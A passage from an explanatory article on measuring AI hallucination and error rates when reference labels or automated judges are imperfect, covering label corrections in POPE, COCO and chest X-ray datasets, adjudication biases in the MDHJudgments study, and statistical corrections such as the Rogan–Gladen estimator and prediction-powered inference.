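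Correcting a published rate therefore requires knowing both how many labels are wrong and how the model answered on the mislabeled images. Rechecking only the images where the model and the label disagree would miss every hidden fabrication, because the model and the label agree on those images.

### Why some rankings change and others hold

Correcting the POPE labels reshuffled the ranking by F1. The figures below are averages over the three sets.

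| Model | F1 rank, original → corrected | F1 | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 → 10 | 90.1% → 91.3% | 98 → 12 | 217 → 215 |
| Ovis2-8B | 2 → 3 | 90.0% → 94.1% | 210 → 64 | 76 → 77 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 → 2 | 88.7% → 94.1% | 254 → 78 | 64 → 60 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 → 4 | 87.4% → 92.9% | 305 → 117 | 40 → 44 |

The first two models nearly tied in an earlier section. Most of Ovis2-8B's apparent omissions were "no" answers about objects that were absent or ambiguous. The original labels had lowered the scores of models that answer "yes" less readily, and this effect was large compared with the differences between models, since the top 11 were within 1.3 points of each other. The rankings by precision and by recall stayed roughly the same, because each depends largely on how often a model answers "yes".

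A much larger relabeling project had a different outcome. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabeled COCO (also called MSCOCO), Pascal VOC, and the driving collections Cityscapes and KITTI. Annotators first marked every possible object in each image, with later annotators adding any that earlier ones had missed. Others then drew a box around each object, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained.

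Relabeling COCO's 5,000 validation images raised the number of labeled objects by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. The increase was 5% on Cityscapes, 9% on Pascal VOC and 60% on KITTI. Many of the new objects are tiny. On COCO, 2,685 of them were at least 40 pixels tall and supported by at least 80% of the annotators' judgments, which is equal to 7.3% of the original total. Experts who reviewed 600 COCO images found that the original labels missed 13.1% of the visible objects and the new labels missed 6.1%.

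A 40% increase in the number of labeled objects is compatible with the finding that only 1.7% of POPE's "no" labels are wrong, because labeling another object of a kind already labeled in the image doesn't change any POPE label. For example, a tenth person in a crowd adds to the number of objects but doesn't change the answer to "Is there a person in the image?"

Penquitt and colleagues tested six object detectors with both sets of labels, using average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. On COCO, the scores fell by up to 5.2 points, but the only changes in rank were two swaps between neighbors. The first and last detectors had been 28 points apart, so a loss of a few points could reorder only those that were already close. Average precision also doesn't depend on a detector's tendency to answer "yes" at one particular threshold, and differences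 in that tendency separated the models on POPE.

On KITTI, however, the ranking changed. Three detectors trained on KITTI's own labels had led with scores between 65% and 79%, and all three fell to about 27%. Grounding DINO, which can search for any object named in text, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%, moving from fourth place to first. KITTI's annotators had left some regions of the images unlabeled. The three leaders had probably learned to ignore the same kinds of object, so correlated errors had again raised their scores.

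### Labels taken from radiology reports

Chest X-ray collections such as CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR contain hundreds of thousands of images, too many for radiologists to label by hand. Instead, a program extracts a label for each of 14 categories from the report a radiologist wrote when the X-ray was taken. The program may extract the wrong label, and the report may differ from what the image shows.

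Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to check the labels of 120 images from each of these two collections. The radiologists agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and the written report supported the radiologist in 64 of these. Most of these errors therefore arose when the program extracted the label from the report. One X-ray was labeled "pneumonia" although its report read "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia."

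These figures don't give the error rate of a whole collection. The sample had 20 images for each of six labels, five of which were diseases, so it mainly tested positive labels. The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images, so some of the disagreement comes from X-rays that are hard to read.

The second source of error is that a report can differ from what radiologists see in the image, and better software would not remove it. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) isolated this error by using radiologists to label both. For 500 chest X-rays, five radiologists labeled the images without the reports, and another labeled the reports without the images. The two sets of labels agreed poorly, with an average Cohen's kappa between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how uncertain labels were treated.

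The table shows how two findings differed and how the difference would affect the measured rate for a model with a true false positive rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 95%. The calculations assume that the image labels are correct, that uncertain report labels agree with them, and that errors are independent.

| | Enlarged heart | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the image | 151 | 104 |
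| Present in the image, negative by the report | 101 | 11 |
| Absent from the image, positive by the report | 15 | 65 |
| Wrong "no" labels ($r$) | 23% | 3% |
| Wrong "yes" labels ($q$) | 23% | 41% |
| Apparent false positive rate | 24% | 5% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 74% | 57% |

For an enlarged heart, the main problem is how to interpret reports that don't mention it. Patients in intensive care have many X-rays in a row, and radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something important about it has changed. They can also leave the heart out because it looks normal. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) notes that some radiologists routinely omit normal findings. A missing mention therefore doesn't establish that a finding is absent.

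For pleural effusion, the problem is mostly the reverse. The radiologist who wrote the report could see earlier X-rays and the patient's history, and might describe an effusion as "decreased" when little of it remained visible. The radiologists who saw only the current image often judged that there was no effusion. If a model reports an effusion from such an image alone, the claim is ungrounded, but it would be scored as correct against a label taken from the report.

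Jain and colleagues labeled only the summary section of each report, so findings mentioned elsewhere counted as absent. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) used the full findings and summary sections of CheXpert reports. It counted a finding as present if either of two radiologists thought it at least probable in the image. Among X-rays whose reports did not mention the finding in question, an enlarged heart was present in 14 of 195 (7.2%), atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) in 21 of 213 (9.9%) and pleural effusion in 16 of 81 (19.8%). These shares are direct estimates of $r$ among unmentioned findings, though the samples are small and the "either radiologist" rule probably raises them. Even the lowest of these shares, 7.2%, would make a false positive rate that is really 2% look like 8.7%.

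Radiologists' reports can omit findings, which affects studies that use labels drawn from them, such as *HalluCXR* with its MIMIC-CXR labels. Some of the fabrications *HalluCXR* counted were probably real findings that the radiologist had not written down.

An alternative is to score a finding only when the report explicitly affirms or denies it. Durugöl, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, compared this rule with counting unmentioned findings as absent, using the same model on abdominal CT scans. The area under the ROC curve, averaged over 30 findings, was 92.3% when they skipped unmentioned findings and 88.9% when they counted them as absent. Label errors probably explain some of the gap, but the two rules also test different cases. Radiologists tend to write down the absences that matter for a particular patient, and these may be easier or harder to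 recognize than the rest.

Report labels are better for training than for testing. When Durugöl and colleagues randomly changed the status of a fifth of the findings in their training data, for example from present to absent, the model lost only 1.2 points on chest scans. Random errors in training partly cancel out with enough examples, but in a test, every wrong label that the model contradicts counts as a model error.

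Systematic omissions are more harmful because models can learn them. Kobayashi and colleagues deleted true findings from 10%, 20% and 30% of the positive reports used to train MedGemma, a medical vision-language model. With ordinary preference training, which treated the deleted findings as absent, the model's sensitivity fell further with each increase. If the test labels come from reports with the same gaps, the model's omissions will match the labels and be scored as correct. A better model that mentions the unreported findings would appear to fabricate more findings.

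The gaps also aren't always random. Kobayashi and colleagues found that X-rays with an unreported enlarged heart differed measurably from those where the report mentioned it. They detected no such difference for atelectasis or pleural effusion. A model's sensitivity to reported cases of an enlarged heart may therefore be a poor guide to its sensitivity to unreported ones, which is the figure the formula uses.

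### Ambiguous images

Some labeling questions have no right answer. MSCOCO annotators were inconsistent about whether a teddy bear is a "bear" and whether an airport vehicle is a "car". A model that labels a teddy bear a "bear" has recognized the object correctly but uses the word differently from some annotators.

Neuhaus and Hein dropped ambiguous questions, which avoids arbitrary penalties but also removes many borderline cases. The removal was uneven, since 7.3% of the "no" questions were ambiguous in the adversarial set, compared with 1.3% in the random set. Together with the label corrections, it also upset POPE's even split, leaving an average of about 1,180 "yes" and 1,549 "no" questions per set. Accuracy and F1 are therefore not directly comparable between the original and revised versions.

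Penquitt and colleagues kept the ambiguity by recording how the judgments of at least 11 people were divided. An object that seven of 11 people call a car is labeled 64% car instead of "yes". But the wording of the question can affect the division. Annotators who saw a proposed class for a kitchen object in COCO gave that class about 17 percentage points more support than annotators who saw no proposal. A statistical correction reduced the difference to about seven points.

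Evaluators can also score uncertain items both ways and publish the range. Jain and colleagues did this when comparing the report labels with the image labels. For an enlarged heart, the F1 score ranged from 0.42 to 0.46, so the uncertain labels made little difference. For atelectasis it ranged from 0.23 to 0.60, which is too wide for any single figure to be meaningful. Scoring both ways needs no extra annotators once the uncertain items are marked, and readers can see whether the ambiguity is large enough to affect a comparison between models.

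## What happens when annotators miss errors, or a model helps to set the reference?

The benchmarks in the last section compare a model's output with labels that describe the image. Other studies have people, or another model, read the output and mark wrong or unsupported claims. This suits open-ended text because nobody has to list the possible findings in advance. However, people overlook errors in long, mostly correct answers, and a model that helps them find errors also influences what counts as one.

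### Medical chatbot answers in MDHJudgments

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied both problems. Its dataset, MDHJudgments, contains 541 chatbot answers to questions that patients or parents might ask about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. Gemma3-12b and Qwen3-32b wrote 401 of the answers, and GPT-4.1 wrote the other 140 with a prompt designed to make it insert a factual error. The chatbots had no source text, so the target condition was a factual error rather than an ungrounded claim, but finding either one in a long text is a similar task.

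Twenty first-pass annotators read the answers and marked errors section by section, a section being roughly a paragraph. They were medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers. GPT-5 then read the same sections as an automated judge and gave a short reason for each error it reported. Finally, adjudicators ruled on 834 sections where something suggested an error:

| Reason for adjudication | Sections |
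|---|---|
| First-pass annotators disagreed with each other | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 flagged an error | 389 |
| The prompt had probably produced an error, but nobody flagged it | 35 |
| Annotators flagged an error, but GPT-5 did not | 8 |

Two groups adjudicated every one of these sections. A group of 21 general practitioners relied on what they already knew and found errors in 692 sections. A group of 156 fact-checkers had to look for published evidence and found errors in 596. (In a few other sections, adjudicators from the same group disagreed.)

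The main analysis covers 1,741 sections that contained a claim and had at least two first-pass annotators. The annotators all agreed on 1,339 of these, of which they judged only six to contain an error. The table shows how individual annotators and GPT-5 scored against different reference standards.

| Tested | Reference standard | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual annotators | Adjudicated by doctors | 87% | 21% |
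| Individual annotators | Adjudicated by fact-checkers | 75% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | Adjudicated by doctors | 90% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | Adjudicated by fact-checkers | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | Unanimous annotators only | 2% | 83% |

A single annotator found only about a fifth of the errors. Medical professionals found 12%, students 22% and AI researchers 37%. Students and researchers had to look up at least one source per answer, while professionals were not required to, which may explain the gap. The groups also read different sections, so this is not a controlled comparison. Many of the missed errors were important. In 35% of their initial judgments, the adjudicating doctors reported an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

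The 2% precision in the last row is weak evidence about GPT-5, because the reference contained only six errors. Even a judge that found all six would have a precision of 2.4% if it flagged 250 sections. GPT-5 found five of the six, and its other flags were counted as false alarms against the reference. The adjudicators later confirmed most of these flags, so a developer with only the first-pass labels would have rejected a useful judge.

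Cecil and Freedman found similar gaps in MedExpert, an older dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Doctors reviewed 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged but MedExpert treated as correct, and found errors in 51. They also reviewed 59 sections that MedExpert labeled as errors but GPT-5 had passed, and found errors in only 32. Some of these differences come from MedExpert's narrower definition of an error, which focused on potential harm to patients.

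### Why the 90% is unreliable too

The doctors who adjudicated GPT-5's work read its reasons before they finished judging it. They first gave their own opinion, reporting an error in 65% of cases, no error in 22%, and a need for more research in 12%. They then read the comments from GPT-5 and the annotators. Doctors who had not reported an error answered a further question, which began "Assuming the comments are correct". Their answers changed nearly all of the "needs research" cases and about a third of the "no error" cases to errors. This raised the share of cases with an error from 65% to 85%, so nearly a quarter of the error verdicts came only after the doctors were told to assume the comments were correct.

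Some of these changes were improvements. One doctor accepted a statement that ulcerative colitis causes greasy stools, then agreed with GPT-5's objection that it usually doesn't. The disease affects a part of the gut beyond where fat is absorbed. But the study can't separate corrections like this from cases where a doctor deferred to a persuasive mistake. The fact-checkers were somewhat protected from such mistakes because they had to look for evidence, but they also saw the comments first.

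Incorporation bias arises when the index test's own output helps to set the reference standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect a faulty brain shunt, a tube that drains fluid. The reference standard was the decision to operate, and clinicians often use the test under study when making such decisions. A related problem, diagnostic review bias, arises when people who know that the index test was positive search harder for signs of disease. Both biases could have raised GPT-5's precision in MDHJudgments.

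GPT-5 also helped choose which sections the adjudicators saw, so the reference is more complete for errors that GPT-5 found than for those another judge might find. To measure this effect, Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times with the same prompt, and Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times, without sending the new findings for adjudication. Against the doctors' reference, GPT-5's median precision fell from 90% to 82% and its recall from 71% to 67%. Gemini had 83% precision and 59% recall.

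The new figure of 82% may be too low, because a real error that a new run finds counts as a false alarm if nobody had flagged it before. It may also be too high, because the reference still contains verdicts that the original comments influenced. The finding that GPT-5 catches far more errors than a single annotator is more secure, because the gap in recall remained above 40 percentage points in the new runs.

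### Rechecking only the disagreements

Sending only disputed cases for a second opinion seems efficient, and medical researchers have often done the same. They compare a new test with an older, imperfect one, recheck the patients on whom the two disagree, and correct the older test's results. This is discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for companies seeking approval from the US medical regulator, advises against using the corrected results to calculate accuracy. It gives an example with 220 people:

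| New test | Older test | People | Truly have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

A discrepant analysis rechecks the nine people in the middle two rows and assumes that the tests were right about the other 211. In fact, both tests were wrong about seven of those, including six people with the condition whom both had missed. The new test's apparent accuracy is as follows:

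| Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Older test | 90.9% | 97.2% |
| Older test, corrected where the two disagreed | 97.8% | 100% |
| True status of all 220 people | 86.3% | 99.4% |

Using the older test alone as the reference overstated the new test's sensitivity by about five points, and the corrections increased the overstatement to more than 11. Rechecking can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so the new test can only appear to improve. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise the agreement. Here, flipping a coin for each of the nine people would raise it from 95.9% to about 98% on average.

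MDHJudgments has the same weakness, although it drew on several annotators as well as the judge. At least 907 of the 1,741 sections were never adjudicated, nearly all because the annotators and GPT-5 agreed that they were sound. Nobody flagged 35 sections with probable inserted errors, which suggests that such agreement can be wrong. In the adjudicated sections, GPT-5 flagged 75% of the errors that the doctors confirmed. If a tenth of 900 unchecked sections contained an error, this share would fall to 67%.

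The FDA recommends rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well. In the example above, suppose researchers recheck all nine disagreements, all 40 double positives and a random third of the 171 double negatives. They would expect to find two people with the condition among those 57 double negatives. Each of the two represents three people, so the researchers would estimate that both tests missed six people, and their estimate of sensitivity would be the correct 86.3%.

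However, the estimate then depends on very few cases. About one time in twelve, the random third would include none of the six missed people, and the sensitivity would again appear to be 97.8%. Larger samples reduce this risk but take more work. In MDHJudgments, adjudicating all the unchecked sections would have more than doubled the work, while adjudicating a random sample of 200 would have added about a quarter.

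### Partial and differential verification

Verification bias arises when only some cases receive the reference standard (partial verification), or when all cases are checked but by different methods (differential verification). *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that partial verification usually makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low, because cases that test positive are more likely to be checked. Differential verification can shift the results in either direction.

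Suppose a detector checks 1,000 claims, of which 200 are ungrounded. It flags 160 of the ungrounded claims and 80 of the 800 grounded ones.

| How the claims are checked | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Experts check all 1,000 claims | 80% | 90% |
| Partial: experts check the 240 flagged claims and 76 of the other 760, and the rest are left out | 98% | 47% |
| Differential: experts check the flagged claims, and a quick method that misses half of all ungrounded claims checks the rest | 89% | 90% |

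If the 76 claims were a random sample, the partial results are easy to correct by counting each of those claims ten times. Correcting the differential results requires knowing how many ungrounded claims the quick method misses, which a study may not have measured.

*HalluCXR* used differential verification when it compared how often its six models made severe errors. A Gemini model judged five of the models, but Wang and Li checked GPT-5.1 with keyword matching alone. This avoided the bias of a circular evaluation, since GPT-5.1 served as a second judge of the other five, but checking the models in different ways also biased the comparison.

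They report severe errors in 46.8% of GPT-5.1's outputs, based on keyword matching, and in 36.4% to 80.2% of the other five models' outputs, based on the judge. For those five models, keyword matching found only 67.5% to 85.3% of the outputs that the judge flagged. If it missed GPT-5.1's severe errors at the same rate, the true rate would be between 55% and 69%. GPT-5.1 would still rank third, but its lead over InternVL2 (71.4%) could shrink from about 25 percentage points to about two. The judge also flagged most of the clean outputs in the validation described earlier, so some of the errors that keyword matching seemed to miss were probably the judge's false alarms.

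The precaution against circularity was also uneven, since a Gemini model judged the outputs of Gemini 3 Flash. It could have judged GPT-5.1 as well. Using a judge from outside the tested model families for all six models would have avoided both problems.

### Blinded panels and composite references

The standard protection against incorporation bias is to hide the index test's results from the people who set the reference. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 medical studies in which a panel of experts, usually two or three people, decided each patient's diagnosis. Of the 53 studies that reported on blinding, 32 withheld at least one test result from the panel, and 23 of these withheld the index test. Two studies asked the panel to decide first without the index test and then again with it.

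This staged approach would suit MDHJudgments, which already recorded the doctors' opinions before they read the comments. Reporting the judge's precision against the opinions from before and after would show how much of it depended on the comments. The initial opinions were not fully blind, however, because the doctors knew that reviewers had noticed problems in each section and could change their first answer later.

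Blinded experts don't know where to look, so they miss most of the errors, as the first-pass annotators did. One compromise is to give adjudicators a specific claim to check, such as "ulcerative colitis causes greasy stools", without telling them who questioned it or why. Mixing in claims that nobody had questioned would show how often adjudicators report an error in any claim they are asked to check. Checking the extra claims would take more expert time, and the doctors in MDHJudgments cost $130 an hour, compared with $30 for the fact-checkers. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare*, consider expense the most important limitation of expert evaluation, especially for large datasets or many models.

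Blinding also doesn't help if the experts and the model tend to miss the same things. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference standard was an expert's reading of the same image the AI system analyzed. One commercial system had a sensitivity of 92.3% against readers of the same X-rays and 47.9% against experts who read three-dimensional scans without seeing the X-rays. The two evaluations covered different patients, so the reference standard may not explain the whole difference, but when an X-ray doesn't show a lesion, both a person and a model can miss it.

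An expert's reading of an X-ray is a suitable reference for whether the image supports a claim. A more detailed scan could reveal a lesion that the X-ray doesn't show, so it would test whether the claim is true rather than whether the image supports it. The expert and the model could still misread the same feature, as annotators and models did in POPE.

A composite reference combines several methods by a fixed rule, such as counting a patient as infected if either a culture or a genetic test is positive. This can reduce the influence of errors that one method shares with the index test. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* illustrates the benefit and the cost with an invented index test whose true sensitivity is 80%:

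| Reference standard | Errors independent | Index test shares errors with test A |
|---|---|---|
| Test A alone | 80.0% | 96.0% |
| Composite of tests A and B | 52.5% | 53.2% |

Shared errors raise the apparent sensitivity by 16 points with test A alone, but by less than one point with the composite. However, the composite makes the sensitivity look far too low whether or not errors are shared, because it includes test B's false positives. The figures in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* imply that test B is positive in 15% of healthy people. Similarly, counting a claim as an error whenever a doctor or a fact-checker objects would find more errors but also include more mistaken objections. The rule must also exclude the judge being tested, or incorporation bias returns.

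Reporting results under several references takes little work once the labels exist. In MDHJudgments, the individual annotators' precision was 87% by the doctors' verdicts and 75% by the fact-checkers', so measured precision depends heavily on who adjudicates. Rechecks can also be reported without changing the main result. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, researchers investigated cases where a new test for joint infections disagreed with the comparison method. They published their findings but calculated the test's accuracy from the original results.

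### When adjudicators still disagree

In MDHJudgments, a second doctor judged 114 of the sections, and the two doctors agreed on 81% of them. That is barely better than chance, because these doctors reported an error about 89% of the time, and two who did so at random would agree on about 80%. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections.

One view is that such disagreement is noise. People get tired, click the wrong button or lack a piece of knowledge, and another reader or better evidence can often settle it. A benchmark also needs an answer for each item to score a detector. Panels in medical studies commonly handle disagreements by discussing the case, bringing in another expert or taking a majority vote, although only 29 of the 81 studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed reported their method.

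The other view is that disagreement between annotators is information about the claim. One chatbot said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. A fact-checker found no mention of this on major hospitals' websites and called it a fabrication, but a doctor said it was a possible complication. A single verdict would hide that the claim is hard to verify. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Dichotomization of the reference standard*, argue that making panels choose between "present" and "absent" can bias the measured accuracy of a test. Some panels use finer categories. The pediatricians in *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children* classified infections without seeing the index test or each other's answers, and cases without a majority were labeled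 "indeterminate".

Reviewers can also agree on a verdict but disagree about the reasons. Another chatbot said that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the usual calories. The fact-checker found hospital guidance that many teenagers with the disease need 30–50% more than others, while the doctor wrote that many children do need two to three times the usual amount. Both recorded a major error in the section, which contained other mistakes.

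Neither view fits every case, but a second round in which each adjudicator sees the other's evidence can help to show which one applies. If one adjudicator then changes their mind, the disagreement probably came from an oversight, although some people may just give way. If both keep their positions, a split label describes the claim better than a forced verdict.

Leaving disputed sections out, as Cecil and Freedman did for their reference standards, is harder to justify because it removes difficult cases. It also misses undetected disputes. Most sections had only one doctor and one fact-checker, so disagreement within each group usually went undetected. At the rates found in sections with two readers from the same group, a second doctor would have disputed about 160 of the 834 verdicts, and a second fact-checker about 270. Cecil and Freedman have published the individual judgments, so other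 researchers can score a detector with the known disputes counted either way.

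## Can the rate be corrected for an imperfect automated judge?

An automated judge flags some outputs that contain no ungrounded claims and misses some that do, so the share it flags differs from the true share. Epidemiologists met the same problem when they used screening tests to estimate how common a disease was. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave the adjustment that researchers still use.

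### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Let $\theta$ be the true share of outputs with an ungrounded claim and $a$ the share that the judge flags. The flags come from the faulty outputs that the judge catches and the sound outputs that it flags by mistake:

$$a = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\theta)$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $a = J\theta + (1-\text{specificity})$, where $J$ is Youden's J. Solving for the true rate gives

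$$\theta = \frac{a + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The numerator subtracts the share of outputs that the judge would flag if every output were sound. Dividing by J then scales the remainder up to give the corrected rate. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% flags 34% of a model's outputs. The corrected rate is 0.14 / 0.70 = 20%, so the raw rate was 14 points too high. If the true rate were 90%, the same judge would flag only 83% of outputs. Its raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 67% and too low when the true rate is above that.

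The formula is undefined when J is zero, because the judge then flags the same share of outputs whatever the true rate is. It gives a negative rate when the judge flags a smaller share of outputs than its assumed false positive rate, either by chance or because the assumed specificity is wrong for these outputs.

### Calibration sets and their uncertainty

Evaluators rarely know a judge's sensitivity and specificity in advance, so they estimate them from a calibration set, which is a sample of outputs that both the judge and human annotators have labeled. The corrected rate therefore estimates the rate those annotators would have found, including their errors.

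Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that covers both sources of uncertainty. If the judge reads $n$ test outputs and the calibration set contains $m_1$ faulty and $m_0$ sound outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0}\right]$$

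The first term comes from the test set and the other two from the calibration set. In the example above, suppose the judge checks 1,000 outputs and people label a separate random sample of 200, about 40 of them faulty. The 95% margin of error is then 8.7 percentage points either side of 20%. If the judge checked a million outputs, the margin would narrow only to 7.6 points, and the remaining margin depends on the number of human labels.

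When ungrounded claims are uncommon, most of the calibration labels should go to sound outputs, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a pilot sample of about ten cases of each kind to choose the mix. In this example, the best split is about 168 sound outputs to 32 faulty ones, which is close to what a random sample would contain. Using 100 of each would widen the margin to 10 points.

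In simulations with 200 calibration labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the judge's uncorrected verdicts almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

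An evaluator who has human labels could also estimate the rate from those labels alone. In the example, the 200 labels would estimate the 20% rate with a margin of error of 5.5 points, compared with 8.7 for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected judge gives a better estimate than its calibration labels alone. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can meet it only if J is at least 0.71, and even a judge with both at 90% meets it only for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

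### HalluCXR's judge

The judge in *HalluCXR* shows how badly the correction behaves when J is small. These are the counts from Wang and Li's validation, discussed earlier:

| | Hallucination (by annotators) | No hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags** | 171 | 34 |
| **Judge does not flag** | 1 | 4 |

Despite the F1 score of 0.907, J is only about 0.10 (99.4% sensitivity and 10.5% specificity). Because the correction divides by J, each percentage point of error in the apparent rate moves the corrected rate by about ten points. The corrected rate would be 56% if the judge flagged 95% of a model's outputs and 66% if it flagged 96%. True rates from 0% to 100% correspond to apparent rates between 89.5% and 99.4%.

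The specificity is also based on only 38 outputs. If the judge had cleared five of them instead of four, the correction would turn an apparent rate of 95% into 65%, and if it had cleared three, into 40%. With 2,568 outputs per model, the margin of error around the 56% would be about 45 points, nearly all of it from the calibration set. The correction is therefore useless here, but the calculation does show that the judge's verdicts provide little information about the rate.

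Wang and Li call the judge's low Cohen's kappa, 0.150, a "base-rate artifact" and report F1 as the main measure. Kappa does depend on the base rate, but the base rate doesn't explain the low value here. If the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity on an even mix of faulty and sound outputs, kappa would fall to 0.10.

Their keyword matching performed far better. Its published precision, recall and kappa on 250 annotated outputs imply about 165 true positives, 4 false positives, 10 false negatives and 71 true negatives, for a J of about 0.89. If that accuracy held for every model, the correction would change the headline range from 61.9–82.3% to about 64–87%.

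### Prediction-powered and efficient estimators

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the human labels only to measure the judge's accuracy, although labels on a random sample can also be used to estimate the rate directly. Newer methods use the labels for both purposes. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's rate on the test set and subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set. If the judge flags 68 of the 200 calibration outputs in the example and people find 40 of them faulty, the judge overcounts by 14 points, and the test-set rate is corrected from 34% to 20%. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

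In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose an estimator that uses the share of faulty outputs among those the judge flags and among those it doesn't. In the calibration set, 36 of the 68 flagged outputs are faulty (53%), as are 4 of the 132 unflagged ones (3%). Applying these shares to the flagged 34% and unflagged 66% of the test set gives an estimated rate of 34% × 0.53 + 66% × 0.03 = 20%. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, their estimator is as precise as PPI++ and maximum likelihood (choosing the values that make the data most probable), and that no standard estimator is more precise under the same assumptions.

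Their formulas give the following margins for the running example:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.3 |
| 200 human labels alone | ±5.5 |
| PPI++, efficient estimator or maximum likelihood | ±4.7 |

Chen and colleagues found larger differences in real data. They used 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the votes for calibration. On a scale from zero to one, the 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan–Gladen estimator and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the efficient methods. But the 41 to 49 calibration votes alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide, so the judges added little or nothing, because their J values, between 0.14 and 0.46, were too low.

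The efficient methods, however, require the calibration set to have the same true rate as the test set, because they rely on how often a flag is correct, which changes with prevalence. Suppose an evaluator reuses the 200 labels for a model whose true rate is 50%. The judge flags 55% of its outputs, and the efficient estimator gives a rate of roughly 30%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives 50%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same.

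Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where only the Rogan–Gladen estimator remained unbiased when the two rates differed. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports the same weakness in the rival method it proposes for continuous scores, which was off by up to 0.14 when the rates differed, while the Rogan–Gladen estimator's average bias stayed below 0.007. The efficient methods are therefore the better choice when people label a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. The Rogan–Gladen estimator suits calibration sets from elsewhere, but only if the judge's accuracy carries over to those outputs.

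### Constrained maximum likelihood

With few human labels, an estimator can produce implausible values for the judge's accuracy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate, the judge's sensitivity and its false positive rate together by maximum likelihood, but restricts the sensitivity and false positive rate to ranges. Each range has a 75% probability of containing the judge's true value, given the human labels, so it narrows as the number of labels grows.

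The restriction makes the estimate more stable but biases it if a range is wrong. An analysis of the simpler case where the judge's accuracy is fixed at assumed values shows that this bias does not shrink with more data, so the unrestricted method is more accurate once there is enough data. The false positive rate matters most when failures are rare. At a true failure rate of 5%, an error in the assumed false positive rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity.

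Shen and colleagues tested the method on a toxic-comment classifier built on Qwen2.5-0.5B and on unsafe answers from Alpaca-7B, using Llama models as judges. Both tested models are old and small. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the efficient methods, roughly the reduction that 10% more human labels would give. Estimating the judge's accuracy separately at different levels of its confidence lowered the error by up to about 30%, which suggests that a single sensitivity and specificity described these judges poorly.

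### A deployed judge that missed most defects

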